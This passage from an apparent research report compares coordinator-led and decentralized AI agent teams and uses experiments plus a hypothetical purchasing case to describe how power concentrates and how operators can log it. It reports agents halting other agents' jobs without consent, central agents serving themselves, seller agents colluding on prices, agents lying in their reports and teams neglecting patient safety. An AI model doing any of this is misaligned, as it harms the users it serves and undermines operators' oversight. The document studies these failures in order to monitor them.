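Environmental conditions also affect how operators set up their agents. If a team gets more done with a coordinator, its operator has a reason to install one, whether or not the agents would choose one themselves.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same total computing allowance for a team as for a single agent. In centralized teams, a coordinator handed out subtasks and combined the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated until they agreed. These are the average success rates:

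| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The coordinator's team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis and 50.3 percent worse at planning. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research separately. In the planning task, each step depends on the last, and coordinators split work among three agents that one agent could do in three steps. On a sixth task, which involved working from a computer's command line, using a coordinator lowered the success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 percent. Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

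In financial analysis, debating teams did nearly as well without a coordinator, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. Kim and colleagues report that coordinators limited the spread of errors. They estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors 4.4 times in centralized teams, 7.8 times in debating teams and 17.2 times when agents worked separately. But they based this estimate on the agents' work records, and the teams' final error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

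#### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The agents that Kim and colleagues tested shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents whose users wanted different things. In the environment closest to a shared company budget, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and their jobs needed more tokens than the overnight budget allowed. In one case, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. These are the results as a share of the best achievable value:

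| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

The jobs started automatically, so when the agents did nothing, unimportant work used up the budget. Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents in teams of four took at least one action, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

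Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other every agent still could, but the users told their agents to follow the lead. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Only the first version is centralized control in the sense used here, so the gain did not depend on taking power away from the other agents. The lead's instructions to use tokens where they did the most good may also explain some of the gain.

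Other fixes worked without centralizing control. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent of a single agent serving all patients. Among the personal assistants, letting only a lead place the order hardly helped. In repeats of failed Opus 5 runs, the group honored the special request 45.5 percent of the time with no change, 47.4 percent with a lead, and 73.1 percent when the agent could not place the order until it had read its messages.

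In some tasks, giving each agent a different number in its prompt can replace a coordinator. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that could complete at most eight jobs. The numbers raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 completed jobs with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another, probably because they kept identical agents from all making the same choice. They did not help a third model, whose agents always chose the same resource.

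#### Naming a safety lead

In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, teams of coding agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

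The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the gap was 59 percentage points, even though the team had a manager. It was 35 to 36 points for two other Claude models and at most 5 points for the remaining two.

The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. Telling every coder that they were responsible, or sending all safety concerns to the manager, did not close the gap. More central control was not enough by itself, since the safety lead's effect was uneven and only a safety lead combined with a written safety specification worked reliably.

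Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Ordinary teams tested the finished program less often and fixed fewer of the dangers they found, and these differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the lead, because the researchers observed these behaviors but did not vary them separately.

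### What a single center risks

These results give an operator good reasons to centralize. A single agent in control may get twice as much value from a tight budget, and if something goes wrong, the operator knows which agent to examine. Scarcity can therefore lead an operator to put one agent in control even if every agent would have voted against it. Someone who wants to prevent this should offer the operator another way to handle scarcity, such as clearer priorities, before trying to change how the agents vote.

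A center that maximizes total value can leave some users with nothing. In the case with 288 million tokens of demand, suppose it allocates the full 72 million needed to gather evidence for an executive review. The remaining 28 million cover five of a second user's ten jobs, and the other two users get nothing. This may be the best use of the budget, but it gives users who get less than they need a reason to exaggerate how urgent their work is.

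A central agent may believe false reports from other agents. Anthropic tested this with an agent that chose between options, such as routes, based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62 percent for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. A central agent's mistake affects every agent that relies on it at once, and a backup running on the same model may repeat it. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently made the same choice when naming their copy of a project.

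A center may also use its power for its own benefit, as centers did about half the time in the delegation game of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. If it serves competing companies, it can help them collude. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, those with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A center that handles rivals' orders could serve as such a channel.

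One way to limit these risks is to give a second agent authority over the first. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of agents write consulting proposals, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

### Thirty purchasing agents with one budget

In a hypothetical case, six firms buy supplies together to get a discount, and each runs five purchasing agents. The agents compare suppliers and negotiate prices. They need 140 million tokens a day for this, but their shared computing budget is 100 million. Any agent can pause another agent's job or hand this right to another agent. A firm can appoint a leader among its own five agents but can't give orders to another firm's agents, so the agents choose for themselves whether to follow an agent from another firm.

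| Condition | Predicted direction | Strength of the evidence | Early sign to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: the meter charges 10% of jobs to the wrong agent | Toward a center, especially if it alone sees the correct bills | Moderate for people, none for AI agents | Share of billing disputes that one agent settles |
| Cost: reading another agent's records uses tokens | Toward a center | Fairly strong for people, indirect for AI agents | Share of all checks that one agent carries out |
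| Scarcity: demand is 40% above the budget | Unclear if agents choose, toward a center if operators do | Mixed for people, direct but recent for operators | Who pauses other agents' jobs, and whether the owner agreed |
| Scale: 30 agents | Toward several centers | Weak, mainly one simulation with ten runs | Effective number of agents holding the right to pause |
| Exit: a firm that leaves loses the discount | Fewer agents hand over power, but a center lasts longer | Moderate for people, weak for AI agents | Attempts to take power back, and how long each takes |

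**Monitoring.** A wrong charge can make an agent that kept to its share look like it overspent. The operator should log how often peers pause such an agent's jobs and how often a center does. The explanation from the experiments with people fits only if peers make this mistake more often than a center does and agents transfer their rights afterwards.

Suppose checking one agent's records takes 2,000 tokens. If all 30 agents check one another every hour, they use about 42 million tokens a day, over two fifths of the budget. If one agent checks the other 29 instead, it uses 1.4 million. This saving favors having a central agent, but messages to and from that agent could use up part of it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, coordination overhead was 285 percent of a single agent's work in teams with a coordinator and 263 percent in debating teams. The operator should therefore log the tokens spent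 on messages as well as on checks.

**Scarcity.** An equal cut would take 29 percent from every agent. If the firms need equal amounts, a center could instead fund four firms fully, give a fifth 29 percent of what it needs and give the sixth nothing. Four firms would gain and two would lose, so the agents' votes may depend on whether they know in advance which firms will lose. Control can also shift without a vote. In the token-budget tests by Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. If one agent starts doing this more often, that is an early warning of such a shift, even if the agent's formal rights have not changed.

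**Scale.** If 30 agents hold the right to pause equally, the effective number of power holders is 30. If each firm's agents give this right to one of their own, the number falls to 6. If two of those six then hand all their power to a third, it falls to 3, and one agent holds half the power. The prediction of several centers rests mainly on the delegation game, in which constituencies of three to seven could be both honest and worth joining. A firm's five agents fit that range. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) supports the same prediction for a different reason, reporting that token use per agent in software development was lowest in teams of about eight.

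The operator should also log how many agents act at all. If most of the 30 stop acting, as happened in the large teams with a token budget, a few agents will decide everything even though all 30 still have equal rights.

A firm can leave the arrangement, but its agents probably cannot make that decision, so a badly treated agent would first have to persuade its operator. The log should include how long that takes and any change to the rules for taking back a delegated right, since a stricter rule can entrench central control before anyone has tried to leave.

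*Let There Be Claws* recommends monitoring the whole network for concentration, in addition to monitoring individual accounts. For the purchasing agents, this means calculating each share by agent, by firm and by model, starting before the budget becomes tight. The record of each transfer of power should also name who made it. If an engineer at one firm changes a setting to make one agent the center for all five of the firm's agents, the effective number falls just as it would if the agents had chosen that center themselves.
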